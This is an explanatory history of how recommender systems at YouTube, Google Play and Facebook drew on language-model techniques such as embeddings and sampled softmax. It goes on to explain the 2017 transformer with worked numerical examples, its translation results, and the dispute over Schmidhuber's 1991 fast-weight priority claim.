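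In the YouTube team's experiments, the network used up to 50 recent watches and 50 recent searches. A layer needs a fixed number of inputs, but some people have watched three videos and others thousands, so the network averaged the vectors. For example, the average of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) is (1, 1). Averaging worked better than the alternatives the team tried, including adding the vectors up. After this step, the largest network had layers of 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 256 units, and the last layer produced the user's vector.

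Averaging word vectors would not work for a language model, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same average. For YouTube, losing the order helped. Suppose someone has just searched for "taylor swift". The most likely next watch is a video on the search results page, so a network given the order of searches will recommend those same videos on the home page. Covington and colleagues found that such recommendations did very badly. Discarding the order made it harder for the network to learn this shortcut.

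New videos were also hard to recommend, because the training data covered several weeks and the network tended to predict a video's average popularity over that time, even if the video had become popular only yesterday. The engineers gave the network the age of each training example as an extra input, then set the age to zero when making recommendations. They trained on all watches, including those on other websites, because a system trained only on its own recommendations would rarely find new videos. They also used the same number of examples from each user so that a few very active people wouldn't dominate the training.

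### A training method from translation

A full softmax over a million videos, with 256 numbers per vector, takes 256 million multiplications for every training example. YouTube instead compared the correct video with a random sample of several thousand others, which made training more than 100 times faster. Sampling requires a correction, for which the engineers cited *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* (Jean, Cho and colleagues, 2014).

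Jean and colleagues wanted to enlarge the vocabulary of Montreal's attention-based translator. Its 30,000 French words covered 94.6% of the words in the French test, and 30,000 German words would have covered only 87.9% of the German test. A vocabulary of 500,000 words would cover 99.3% in French and 96.1% in German, but computing the softmax over that many words would take far too long.

Ordinary training pushes every wrong word's vector away in proportion to its probability, and Jean's method estimates this effect from a sample. If $s_k$ is the score of word $k$ and $Q(k)$ is the chance of drawing it, the word gets the weight

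$$\omega_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{Q(k)}$$

The program divides each weight by the total for the sample and uses the result in place of the softmax probability.

Dividing by $Q$ corrects for how often each video is drawn. Suppose two wrong videos both score 1, and the program draws a popular one with probability 0.01 and an obscure one with probability 0.001. Their weights are about 272 and 2,718, so when both are in the sample, the obscure video has ten times as much effect. But the popular one is in the sample about ten times as often, so over many examples the two have roughly equal effects. This matches a full softmax, which gives equal probabilities to equal scores.

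Jean and colleagues used a simpler version for translation. They divided the training text into parts and gave each part its own list of, for example, 15,000 or 30,000 words. Every word on a list had the same $Q$, so the correction canceled out. One of their models scored higher on that English-to-French test than any previous single neural translator.

Jean's team based the method on a 2008 paper by Yoshua Bengio and Jean-Sébastien Sénécal about training neural language models faster. The technique passed from language modelling to translation and then to recommendation, with a citation at each step.

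Covington and colleagues said the averaging was inspired by another language model, the version of word2vec that averages neighboring words. They also tried the tree shortcut for the softmax, but it was less accurate because its branches often separated unrelated groups of videos. They took a training method from Jean's translator, but not its attention or its encoder-decoder architecture.

YouTube could make recommendations without computing the softmax, because the videos with the highest probabilities are those whose vectors have the largest dot products with the user's vector. Standard software can find nearly all of these within tens of milliseconds without checking every video.

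### Ranking by expected watch time

The second network scored the few hundred candidates using more detailed information about each video and user. YouTube wanted to rank the videos by expected watch time, the average time people would spend watching a video each time YouTube showed it, counting zero if they didn't click.

The engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. It calculates a score $s$ and turns it into a probability $p = \sigma(s)$. YouTube changed the training by weighting each click by the time $T_i$ that the person then spent watching. The program minimizes

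$$-\sum_{\text{clicked}} T_i \ln p_i \;-\; \sum_{\text{not clicked}} \ln(1-p_i)$$

A click that leads to six minutes of watching therefore counts 12 times as much as one that leads to 30 seconds. Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times:

| | Misleading title | Cooking lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 30 | 10 |
| Average watch after a click | 0.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total watch time | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |
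| Expected watch time per showing | 0.0150 minutes | 0.0600 minutes |
| Odds learned by the network | 15 ÷ 970 = 0.0155 | 60 ÷ 990 = 0.0606 |

The odds, $p/(1-p)$, equal $e^s$. Weighted training pushes them towards the total watch time divided by the number of showings without a click. Ranking by clicks would put the misleading video first, but ranking by these odds puts the cooking lesson first, because its odds are about four times as high.

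The odds are slightly too high in both columns. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) derives the exact relation:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\text{expected watch time}}{1 - \text{click rate}}$$

The method works because people click on few of the videos YouTube shows them. At the click rate the paper gives for YouTube, about 1%, the odds are only 1% too high. At 20%, they would be 25% too high, and videos that attract many clicks would get an unfair advantage.

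### Wide & Deep at Google Play

Embeddings can generalize too much. If two apps have similar vectors, a network will tend to recommend both to the same people, even when there is no record of people who like one installing the other. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (Cheng, Koc and colleagues, 2016) described how Google Play, which had more than a million apps and over a billion active users, dealt with this problem.

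The "wide" part of their model is a logistic regression that can memorize specific combinations. One of its inputs might be 1 if the user has installed Netflix and the store is now showing Pandora, and 0 otherwise. The "deep" part is a neural network. It looks up a vector of 32 numbers for each category, such as the user's language or the app on display, joins these vectors to other inputs to make a list of about 1,200 numbers, and passes the list through three layers. The model adds the two parts' scores:

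$$P(\text{install}) = \sigma(s_{\text{wide}} + s_{\text{deep}} + b)$$

where $b$ is a constant. For example, if the deep part and the constant together give −3, the probability of an install is 4.7%. If the wide part has learned to add 0.5 for Netflix users who see Pandora, the probability rises to 7.6%. The program trains both parts together, so the wide part needs only enough combinations to correct the deep part's mistakes.

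Google trained the model on more than 500 billion examples and tested it for three weeks. Each version ranked apps for a random 1% of users.

| Model | Accuracy on past data (AUC) | Change in installs |
|---|---|---|
| Wide only (the existing system) | 0.726 | n/a |
| Deep only | 0.722 | +2.9% |
| Wide & Deep | 0.728 | +3.9% |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random example that led to an install above a random one that did not. The deep network had a lower AUC on past data than the existing system, yet it led to more installs. Engineers who relied on past data alone would have rejected it. Cheng and colleagues suggested that past data shows only how people responded to the old system's choices, whereas a live system can recommend something new and learn from the response.

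Wide & Deep also had a precedent in language modelling. In 2011 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues had trained a recurrent language model together with a simpler model based on n-grams, which let them use a smaller recurrent network. Cheng and colleagues cited this as related work but named factorization machines as their inspiration, so the link to language models is weaker here than at YouTube. Factorization machines give each input a vector and use the dot product of two vectors to estimate how the two inputs affect the outcome in combination.

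### Facebook's DLRM

Facebook's design made more direct use of factorization machines. Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*, described a network called DLRM that predicts events such as clicks on adverts. It works in four steps:

1. The network looks up a vector for each categorical input, such as the user's ID or the page an advert links to. The vectors are rows in large embedding tables.
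2. A small stack of layers turns all the ordinary numbers, such as the user's age, into one more vector of the same length.
3. The network calculates the dot product of every pair of vectors.
4. A second stack of layers takes the dot products, along with the vector from step 2, and produces the probability of a click.

Suppose the user's vector is (1, 2), the advert's is (2, 0) and the vector from step 2 is (0, 1). The three dot products are 2, 2 and 0, and the final layers receive the list (0, 1, 2, 2, 0). A public advertising dataset that Facebook used has 26 categorical inputs, so with the vector from step 2 there are 27 vectors and 351 dot products.

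Most of the parameters are in the tables. A table with 20 million rows of 64 four-byte numbers takes about 5 GB, so four such tables would not fit on one of the 16 GB GPUs in Facebook's test machine. Naumov and colleagues therefore put different tables on different GPUs but gave every GPU a full copy of the much smaller layers.

This arrangement requires a large exchange of data at every training step. With eight GPUs and a batch of 800 examples, each GPU looks up the vectors from its own tables for all 800. It then sends each of the other seven GPUs the vectors for that GPU's 100 examples, so every GPU has all the vectors for its share of the batch. Google had already combined model and data parallelism to train its neural translator in 2016, so Naumov and colleagues overstated the case when they called the combination a "unique requirement" of DLRM. DLRM was unusual in splitting up its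 tables while copying its other layers.

Facebook released versions of DLRM for Caffe2 and PyTorch, its two open-source toolkits for neural networks. PyTorch could already copy a model to several GPUs and keep the copies synchronized, but neither toolkit could automatically split a model across GPUs, so the team wrote that part itself. PyTorch later became a standard tool for language models, but the DLRM paper doesn't show that recommendation work funded PyTorch or determined its design.

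### How the computing differs from a language model's

A recommender can have billions of parameters but use very few of them at a time. *DeepRecSys* (2020) lists one type of Facebook model with up to 40 tables and about 80 lookups in each. If each lookup reads a row of 32 numbers, the model reads up to about 102,000 numbers from the tables to score one post. A dense language model such as Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, uses almost all of its parameters for every token.

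The lookups themselves involve little arithmetic. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*, compared them with other kinds of layer:

| Operation | Calculations per byte read | Cache misses per 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | 0.25 | 8 |
| Recurrent layer | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Fully connected layer | 18 | 0.2 |
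| Convolutional layer | 141 | 0.06 |

The first figure is 0.25 because the program uses each four-byte number for a single addition. A cache miss happens when the data a processor needs isn't in its small, fast memory, so it has to wait for the main memory. Lookups cause many cache misses because the rows are scattered across the tables and the program seldom reuses a row soon after reading it.

Memory speed can also limit language models, especially when they generate text one token at a time. But they read their weights in a predictable order and can use each weight for every request in a batch, so they benefit greatly from chips with fast arithmetic. The benefit to recommenders varies, since arithmetic-heavy operations took between 30% and 95% of the running time in Facebook's models. At 30%, even infinitely fast arithmetic would make a model only about 1.4 times faster.

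### Recommendation's share of Facebook's AI computing

Gupta and colleagues reported that recommendation models used over 79% of the processor cycles that Facebook's data centers spent on AI inference (running trained networks). Three classes of recommendation model accounted for 65%. Embedding lookups alone took nearly 15%, about 20 times as much as recurrent networks, which were then commonly used for language.

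*Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* (2018) explains that Facebook's image and language models detected objectionable posts and also extracted information that its recommenders used.

The 79% figure is strong evidence that recommendation was Facebook's main use of neural networks. We can learn little from it about GPUs, because it excludes training and Facebook ran these models on Intel CPUs.

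Recommendation models gave Facebook a commercial reason to build large training clusters before ChatGPT existed. *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (2020) reports that the number of training jobs running across several machines had grown by up to seven times, and focuses on what recommendation models needed from such systems. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021) describes ZionEX, a design for training these models that could connect many thousands of machines through their own dedicated network.

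### The GPUs that Meta bought for Reels

Around the time it renamed itself Meta in 2021, Facebook's parent company was trying to catch up with TikTok by promoting Reels, its own short videos. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described what followed in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from people and pages that a user followed, which gave them thousands of candidates. Reels could come from anyone, so the number of candidates rose to hundreds of millions. Meta was slowed down by not having enough GPUs to train the models for this, and Zuckerberg decided to order twice as many as Reels and the feeds needed.

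Patel asked whether Zuckerberg had known that the extra GPUs would be for AI. Zuckerberg said he had expected to use them to train large models, but thought these would probably have to do with content. "And it came from being behind," he said of the decision. This is one executive's recollection of a choice that had turned out well, and he gave no figures for the original order. His account is more believable because he doesn't claim to have foreseen chatbots.

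By the time of the interview, Meta had built two clusters of 22,000 or 24,000 GPUs each for training its biggest models. It had just released the versions of its Llama 3 language model with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and was still training the one with 405 billion. The two clusters held about 13% of the 350,000 GPUs Meta expected to have by the end of the year. Zuckerberg said that many of the other GPUs trained models for Reels and the Facebook and Instagram feeds, and that running models for so many users also took a great deal of computing.

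The interview shows that a shortage of GPUs for recommendation led Meta to buy spare capacity, and that the company had a very large supply of them when it turned to language models. It doesn't establish that Llama 3 ran on the same chips Meta had ordered for Reels. Meta built up its language-model staff separately from its recommendation work. It had run a general AI research laboratory for about ten years, and after ChatGPT appeared it set up a separate group to build large models for its products. Llama is a transformer and has none of DLRM's giant tables of users and adverts.

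## The transformer, 2017

Google's 2016 translator used attention to connect its encoder to its decoder, but both halves were still LSTMs, recurrent networks that worked through a sentence one word at a time. In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which described a translator with no recurrent layers, called the transformer. It relies on self-attention, in which each word takes information directly from the other words in the same sentence. Most of the transformer's parts already existed, and other groups were also trying to replace recurrence.

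### Earlier attempts to do without recurrence

Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) made one of these attempts outside translation. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* describes a program for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In their example, the first sentence says that Bob is in his room but cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. "Bob is awake" follows from this, and "It is sunny outside" contradicts it. A reader can settle both cases by matching "cannot sleep" with "awake" and "thunder and lightning" with "sunny", without working out the whole structure of the first sentence.

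Their network did much the same. It passed each word's vector through a small network, calculated the dot product of each resulting vector from one sentence with each from the other, and used a softmax to find each word's best matches. It then compared each word with its matches and added up the results. It got 86.3% of the test questions right, the same as the best earlier system, an LSTM design with about nine times as many parameters.

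This basic version ignored word order. An optional step added self-attention, in which each word also attended to the other words of its own sentence, with an adjustment for distance. This step raised accuracy to 86.8%. Parikh and colleagues credit the idea of self-attention to a 2016 paper by Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata. The model did about as much arithmetic as an LSTM, but a computer could process all the words at once. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four researchers, later proposed the transformer.

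Meanwhile, two groups were building translators from convolutional networks, which can process many short windows of text at once. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) described ByteNet, DeepMind's character-by-character translator. Each layer combined information from positions spaced apart, and the spacing doubled from one layer to the next, so a few layers could connect distant characters. On English to German, ByteNet scored 23.75 BLEU, higher than Google's GNMT when it also used characters (22.62) but lower than GNMT with word pieces (24.61).

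Nal Kalchbrenner and colleagues wanted a translation network whose running time grew only in proportion to the length of the text. They also wanted it to process positions in parallel, to represent longer source texts with larger representations, and to pass signals between distant words in few steps. The transformer met all of these aims except the one for running time. In their transformer paper, Vaswani and colleagues thank Kalchbrenner for comments and inspiration.

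In May 2017 Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published ConvS2S, which combined convolutions with attention between the two halves. It scored 25.16 on German and 40.46 on French. Both convolutional designs still needed more layers to connect words farther apart.

At Google, Noam Shazeer was working on a different problem, how to give a network more parameters without more arithmetic. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) added "mixture of experts" layers to a smaller version of GNMT. Each layer contained up to 2,048 small networks, and a gate picked a few for each word. The model had 8.7 billion parameters, compared with GNMT's 278 million, but did less than half as much arithmetic per word. It scored 26.03 BLEU on German and 40.56 on French. On data from Google's own translation service, it beat GNMT by one BLEU point after a sixth of the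 training time.

The mixture-of-experts project had already run into the limits of recurrence, though the 2017 transformer itself has no experts. The team put its expert layers between LSTM layers so that a GPU could send all the words of a sentence through the experts in one batch. They suspected that experts inside the LSTMs would be more powerful, but each word would then have had to wait for the previous one, making the large batches impossible.

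### The eight authors

According to the Financial Times article *Transformers*, the collaboration began in a hallway, where Shazeer overheard Uszkoreit and Ashish Vaswani discussing how to improve machine translation. In The Batch's interview *AI Transformed*, Shazeer remembers hearing colleagues say "Let's replace LSTMs with attention" and answering "Heck yeah!"

A footnote in the 2017 paper says that all eight contributed equally and that their names are in random order. It also explains what each one did:

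| Author | Group | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Google Research | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and began testing the idea |
| Ashish Vaswani | Google Brain | Designed and built the first models with Polosukhin |
| Illia Polosukhin | Google Research | Designed and built the first models with Vaswani |
| Noam Shazeer | Google Brain | Proposed scaled dot products, multiple heads and the position encoding |
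| Niki Parmar | Google Research | Built, tuned and tested many variants |
| Llion Jones | Google Research | Wrote the first code, made the model run efficiently and visualized its attention |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Google Brain | Built Tensor2Tensor, the software that replaced the first code, with Gomez |
| Aidan Gomez | University of Toronto, working at Google Brain | Built Tensor2Tensor with Kaiser |

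The transformer's known links to products mostly involve language. Uszkoreit was an engineer in Google's Natural Language Understanding group, and Shazeer had built the spelling corrector for Search. The Financial Times article *Transformers* names Search and Translate as the transformer's original purposes. At least ten of the 40 references in "Attention Is All You Need" are about translation, and none is about recommender systems. This is strong evidence that the design came from translation rather than recommendation.

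### Queries, keys and values

*Transformer*, Google's public announcement of the architecture (Uszkoreit, 2017), uses the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A network needs the word "river" to represent "bank" correctly. A recurrent network must pass information through each word between the two, but self-attention connects them in one step.

Each token enters a self-attention layer as a vector. The layer multiplies that vector by three tables of learned weights to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the vector for "bank", the layer compares the query for "bank" with the key of every token in the sentence. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the new vector. Because keys and values are separate, the numbers that determine a word's relevance can differ from the information it supplies.

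The comparison is a dot product, as in one of Luong's translators, but with a division added. If $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, then

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Suppose the sentence has only three tokens, "the river bank". Let the query for "bank" be (1, 2, 0, 1). Each key has four entries, so the program divides the dot products by √4 = 2. In this invented example, the first entry of each value stands for money and the second for water.

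| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 4) |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The output for "bank" is 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 4) + 0.24 × (2, 2), or about (0.49, 3.15) before rounding the weights. The value for "bank" was ambiguous, with equal amounts of money and water, but the output is mostly about water. The layer calculates outputs for "the" and "river" at the same time, using their own queries. For the whole sentence, the program stacks the queries, keys and values into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and computes

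$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

This consists mainly of two large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very well.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of $d_k$. Its typical size is therefore $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 8 for the 64-number keys in the real model. A softmax turns scores of 8 and 0 into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. At such extremes, a small change in a score hardly affects the weights, so the gradients are very small and gradient descent makes little progress. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 1 and 0, and weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores were why plain dot products had done worse than Bahdanau's scoring method in earlier experiments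 with long vectors.

### Eight heads

A single attention step produces one weighted average, which is limiting if a word needs several kinds of information. A verb might need its subject, its object and a nearby "not". The transformer therefore runs eight attention steps, called heads, side by side, each with its own three weight tables.

Each token's vector has 512 numbers in the standard model, and each head works with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The layer joins the eight heads' outputs into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another weight table. Because the heads are small, all eight together take about as much computation as one full-sized head.

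Some heads learned to track recognizable relationships between words. In one sentence, several heads connected "making" to "more difficult", which came much later. Uszkoreit also describes two nearly identical sentences, one where "it" refers to an animal and one where "it" refers to a street. French needs a different pronoun in each because the two nouns have different genders. The transformer translated both sentences correctly, and Google's existing service did not. One head gave more weight to the correct noun each time. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how often heads follow such clear patterns.

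### The rest of the network

The encoder converts each source token into an embedding of 512 numbers, adds information about its position, and sends the vectors through six layers. Each layer does the following:

1. Self-attention with eight heads mixes information between tokens.
2. The layer adds the result to the vector that came in. This is a residual connection, as in GNMT. It then rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard average and spread, which is called layer normalization.
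3. A feed-forward network processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 2,048 numbers, replaces negative ones with zero, and reduces it to 512 again.
4. The layer adds that result to its own input and normalizes again.

Later designers often put the normalization before each step instead of after it because this made training more stable, as Raschka explains in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*. The title of the 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, understates the role of the feed-forward networks, which contain about 2.1 million of the 3.1 million parameters in each encoder layer.

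Self-attention by itself ignores the order of words, just as YouTube's averaging ignored the order of watched videos. The transformer therefore adds a vector to each embedding that depends on the token's position, $pos$. The entries come in pairs, numbered by $i$:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right)$$

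The first pair is (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. It repeats about every six positions, while the last pair takes around 60,000. Like the hands of a clock, the fast pairs distinguish nearby positions and the slow ones distinguish distant positions. Moving a fixed number of positions rotates a given pair by the same angle wherever the move starts. Vaswani and colleagues hoped this would help the network learn relations such as "two words earlier".

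The decoder also has six layers, but each has an extra attention step whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder. This step does the job that Bahdanau's attention did in earlier translation systems.

The other change is masking, which ByteNet's decoder had also used. In training, the program has the whole correct translation and can process all its words together, but the network must not use a word to predict itself. So the program shifts the translation by one position and blocks attention to later words by replacing their scores with minus infinity. For example, if the decoder is processing "river" in "the river bank" and its scores for the three words are 1, 2 and 3, the program replaces the 3, and the weights become 0.27, 0.73 and 0. With masking, one pass through the network trains it on every next-word prediction in the sentence.

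The decoder finishes with a softmax over the vocabulary and, like earlier translators, writes a new translation one token at a time.

### Why it suited the hardware

Vaswani and colleagues compared layers by their work, the number of steps that must happen in order, and the longest path between two tokens. For $n$ tokens with vectors of $d$ numbers, ignoring constant factors, the comparison looks like this:

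| Layer | Work | Work for $n$ = 50, $d$ = 512 | Steps in order | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 d$ | 1.3 million | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | $n d^2$ | 13.1 million | 50 | 50 |
| Convolutional, window of 3 | $3 n d^2$ | 39.3 million | 1 | About 4 |

The path length for the convolutional layer is for a stack whose gaps grow from layer to layer, like ByteNet's. Short paths matter because error signals tend to fade over many steps, as in plain recurrent networks.

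The tenfold saving in the second row is misleading because the formula for self-attention includes only the comparisons between tokens, not the work done by the feed-forward network or the tables that produce the queries, keys and values. With these included, one encoder layer needs about 160 million multiplications for a 50-token sentence, compared with roughly 105 million for an LSTM layer of the same width.

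The transformer's decisive advantage is that it can do this arithmetic in parallel, which reduces the delays in loading weights that slowed LSTMs on Google's TPU. Shazeer told The Batch that a program multiplying a single vector by a weight table spends 99% of its time reading the table from memory.

Shazeer told Patel that "the algorithms are following the hardware". The transformer's training batches had about 25,000 source tokens, or roughly 3,100 for each of eight GPUs, so each GPU could read an encoder weight once and use it 3,100 times. An LSTM processes each sentence one token at a time, so with the same batch and sentences 25 tokens long, it could process only about 125 tokens per GPU at each step.

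For long texts, self-attention needs more computation than recurrence. By the formulas in the table, the two need equal amounts when the number of tokens equals the width, here 512. At 5,000 tokens, self-attention needs about ten times as much. Beyond about 3,000 tokens, comparisons between tokens take up most of the encoder layer's arithmetic. Few sentences are nearly that long, but books and large programs are much longer.

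Vaswani and colleagues suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens, which saves work but makes the paths longer again. The amount of computation was still a concern in 2025, when Jeff Dean told Patel that plain attention could barely manage millions of tokens and could not reach trillions. Memory is also a problem, because the network stores keys and values for every token at every layer. The standard 2017 decoder stores 6,144 numbers for each token it has written.

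### The translation results

The team trained on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and 36 million English-French ones, using one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs. The base model took 12 hours to train. A larger version, with 16 heads and vectors of 1,024 numbers, took three and a half days. The table gives BLEU scores and estimated training compute in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.

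| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | German cost | French cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| GNMT with extra training | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 | 120 |
| GNMT, several networks | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S, several networks | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
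| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

On German, the big transformer beat the best earlier result by two points, even though that result came from several networks working together. The base model also beat every earlier system, at a seventh of the cost of one GNMT network. On French, the big model narrowly beat the combined networks for about 2% of their cost. (One sentence in the paper gives its French score as 41.0, but the abstract and the results table have 41.8.)

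The base model did worse on French. It scored 38.1, while GNMT scored 39.92 with the extra training and 38.95 without it. The base model had less than a quarter of GNMT's parameters, and it had probably trained on too little of the larger French collection. If sentences averaged 30 tokens, 12 hours of training covered the German data about 18 times but the French data about twice.

The abstract says the French result took "a small fraction" of the computation used to train the best earlier models. That is true, but on German the big model took about as much computation to train as one GNMT network and more than twice as much as ConvS2S. It was more efficient on German only because it scored so much higher. These figures are rough estimates, which Vaswani and colleagues made by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each type of GPU.

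### Which parts mattered

The team also changed one part of the base model at a time and measured the effect on a separate set of German translations:

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Base model | 25.8 |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 |
| 32 small heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |
| Learned position vectors instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 |
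| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Twice as many hidden units in the feed-forward networks | 26.2 |
| Big model | 26.4 |

Models with several attention heads scored higher than a model with one, but too many heads lowered the score. The sine and cosine formulas performed almost the same as learned position vectors, which the team took from ConvS2S. The team kept the formulas because they might work on sentences longer than any in the training data. Wider networks scored higher, an early sign that transformers would benefit from more parameters, though a version with eight layers scored slightly lower than the six-layer base model.

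Dropout improved the transformer's translations more than the extra attention heads did. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct word a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, also helped. Neither technique depends on attention, and the team didn't train an LSTM translator with the same settings, so we can't tell how much of the lead over GNMT came from self-attention and how much from better training.

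The team seems to have learned that attention was the most important part of the model by removing other parts. At a 2024 panel that NVIDIA hosted and reported on, Jones said they had begun "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and that it had improved. He told the Financial Times that the paper's title alluded to the Beatles song "All You Need Is Love".

The last experiment tested the transformer on parsing, or dividing a sentence into nested phrases, such as a noun phrase inside a verb phrase. A network can do this by writing the phrases as a long string of brackets and labels. The standard score, F1, combines the share of the network's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases it finds.

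A four-layer transformer trained on only 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* scored 91.3 at parsing. With the same training data, an earlier recurrent encoder-decoder had scored 88.3 and the best specialized parser 91.7. Training on about 17 million more sentences, mostly parsed by other programs, raised the transformer's score to 92.7. Two systems that used other kinds of training scored higher, at 93.0 and 93.3.

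The parsing results were good for a translation model that the team had barely adapted, and they gave some early evidence that the transformer could do more than translate. But parsing still turns one sequence into another, and the team tested it only on English. The paper includes no experiment where the transformer simply continues a text.

### Schmidhuber's claim to have been first

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, claims to have published a kind of transformer in March 1991. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) limits the claim to transformers with "linearized self-attention", with the further qualification "apart from normalisation". He acknowledges that writing about his own team's work may look like a conflict of interest. *Munich 1991*, a June 2026 essay by Schmidhuber with a preface by the AI researcher David Ha, repeated the claim more boldly.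 In the preface, Ha credits the Munich team with "the very first Transformer variant".

In the 1991 system, a slow network learns in the ordinary way and, for each input, calculates changes to the weights of a second network. These "fast weights" act as a short-term memory. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed how this relates to attention.

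In today's terms, the slow network produces a key and a value for each token. It multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a table called the outer product, and adds this to the fast weights $W$. To retrieve information, the program multiplies the fast weights by a query:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} + v_i k_i^T, \qquad W_i q_i = \sum_{j \le i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_i)$$

The sum on the right is attention without the softmax. Each value counts in proportion to the dot product of its key and the query. The three tokens of "the river bank" give the fast weights

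$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 10 & 4 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying them by the query for "bank", (1, 2, 0, 1), gives (4, 20). Using the raw dot products from the earlier table as weights gives the same answer, since 4 × (0, 4) + 2 × (2, 2) = (4, 20). Schmidhuber is right on this point.

But the softmax makes the weights add up to one, and a slightly higher score can make one token dominate. Without the softmax, the output in the example was (4, 20) instead of (0.49, 3.15), and the output can keep growing as the text gets longer.

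The two designs also store information differently. Fast weights have a fixed size, so the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but old entries interfere with new ones. Schlag and colleagues explain that keys of 64 numbers allow at most 64 entries that don't interfere with each other. The transformer avoids this limit by keeping every key and value, which takes more memory and computation.

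The 1991 formula also had no separate query. The program applied the fast weights directly to the input and passed them through another function after each update. In *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter essay written with AI support, akmaier credits the 2017 team with combining scaled dot products, multiple heads, position information, normalization and a training recipe in a form that suited the hardware, but still argues that researchers should cite the 1991 work more often. That seems fair. The 1991 system had one central operation of a simplified transformer, but not the complete network that Google tested on translation.

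Even if the 1991 work has priority, there is little evidence that it influenced the 2017 team, whose paper doesn't cite it. Schlag and colleagues published their derivation four years after the transformer, although they note that Jimmy Ba and colleagues had linked fast weights to Bahdanau's attention in 2016. Geoffrey Hinton worked on that 2016 paper and on the mixture-of-experts paper with Shazeer, so the idea could have reached the transformer team through him. Nothing in the transformer paper's citations suggests that it did. They lead instead from attention in translation, through work such as Parikh's, to Uszkoreit's proposal.

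Schmidhuber did influence the transformer in another way, through a 2001 paper he wrote with Sepp Hochreiter, Yoshua Bengio and Paolo Frasconi. Vaswani and colleagues cite it when they argue that long paths make learning difficult, which was one of their main reasons for choosing self-attention.

### Were the ideas "in the air"?

Patel asked Shazeer and Dean whether a breakthrough like the transformer was inevitable. Shazeer said the idea did feel "in the air", and mentioned the neural Turing machine, a 2014 network with an external memory, and other work on stores of keys and values. But he added that "you need some group to go do it". Dean thought that many ideas are partly in the air, and that researchers combine several lines of work to solve a new problem, then have to invent whatever is still missing.

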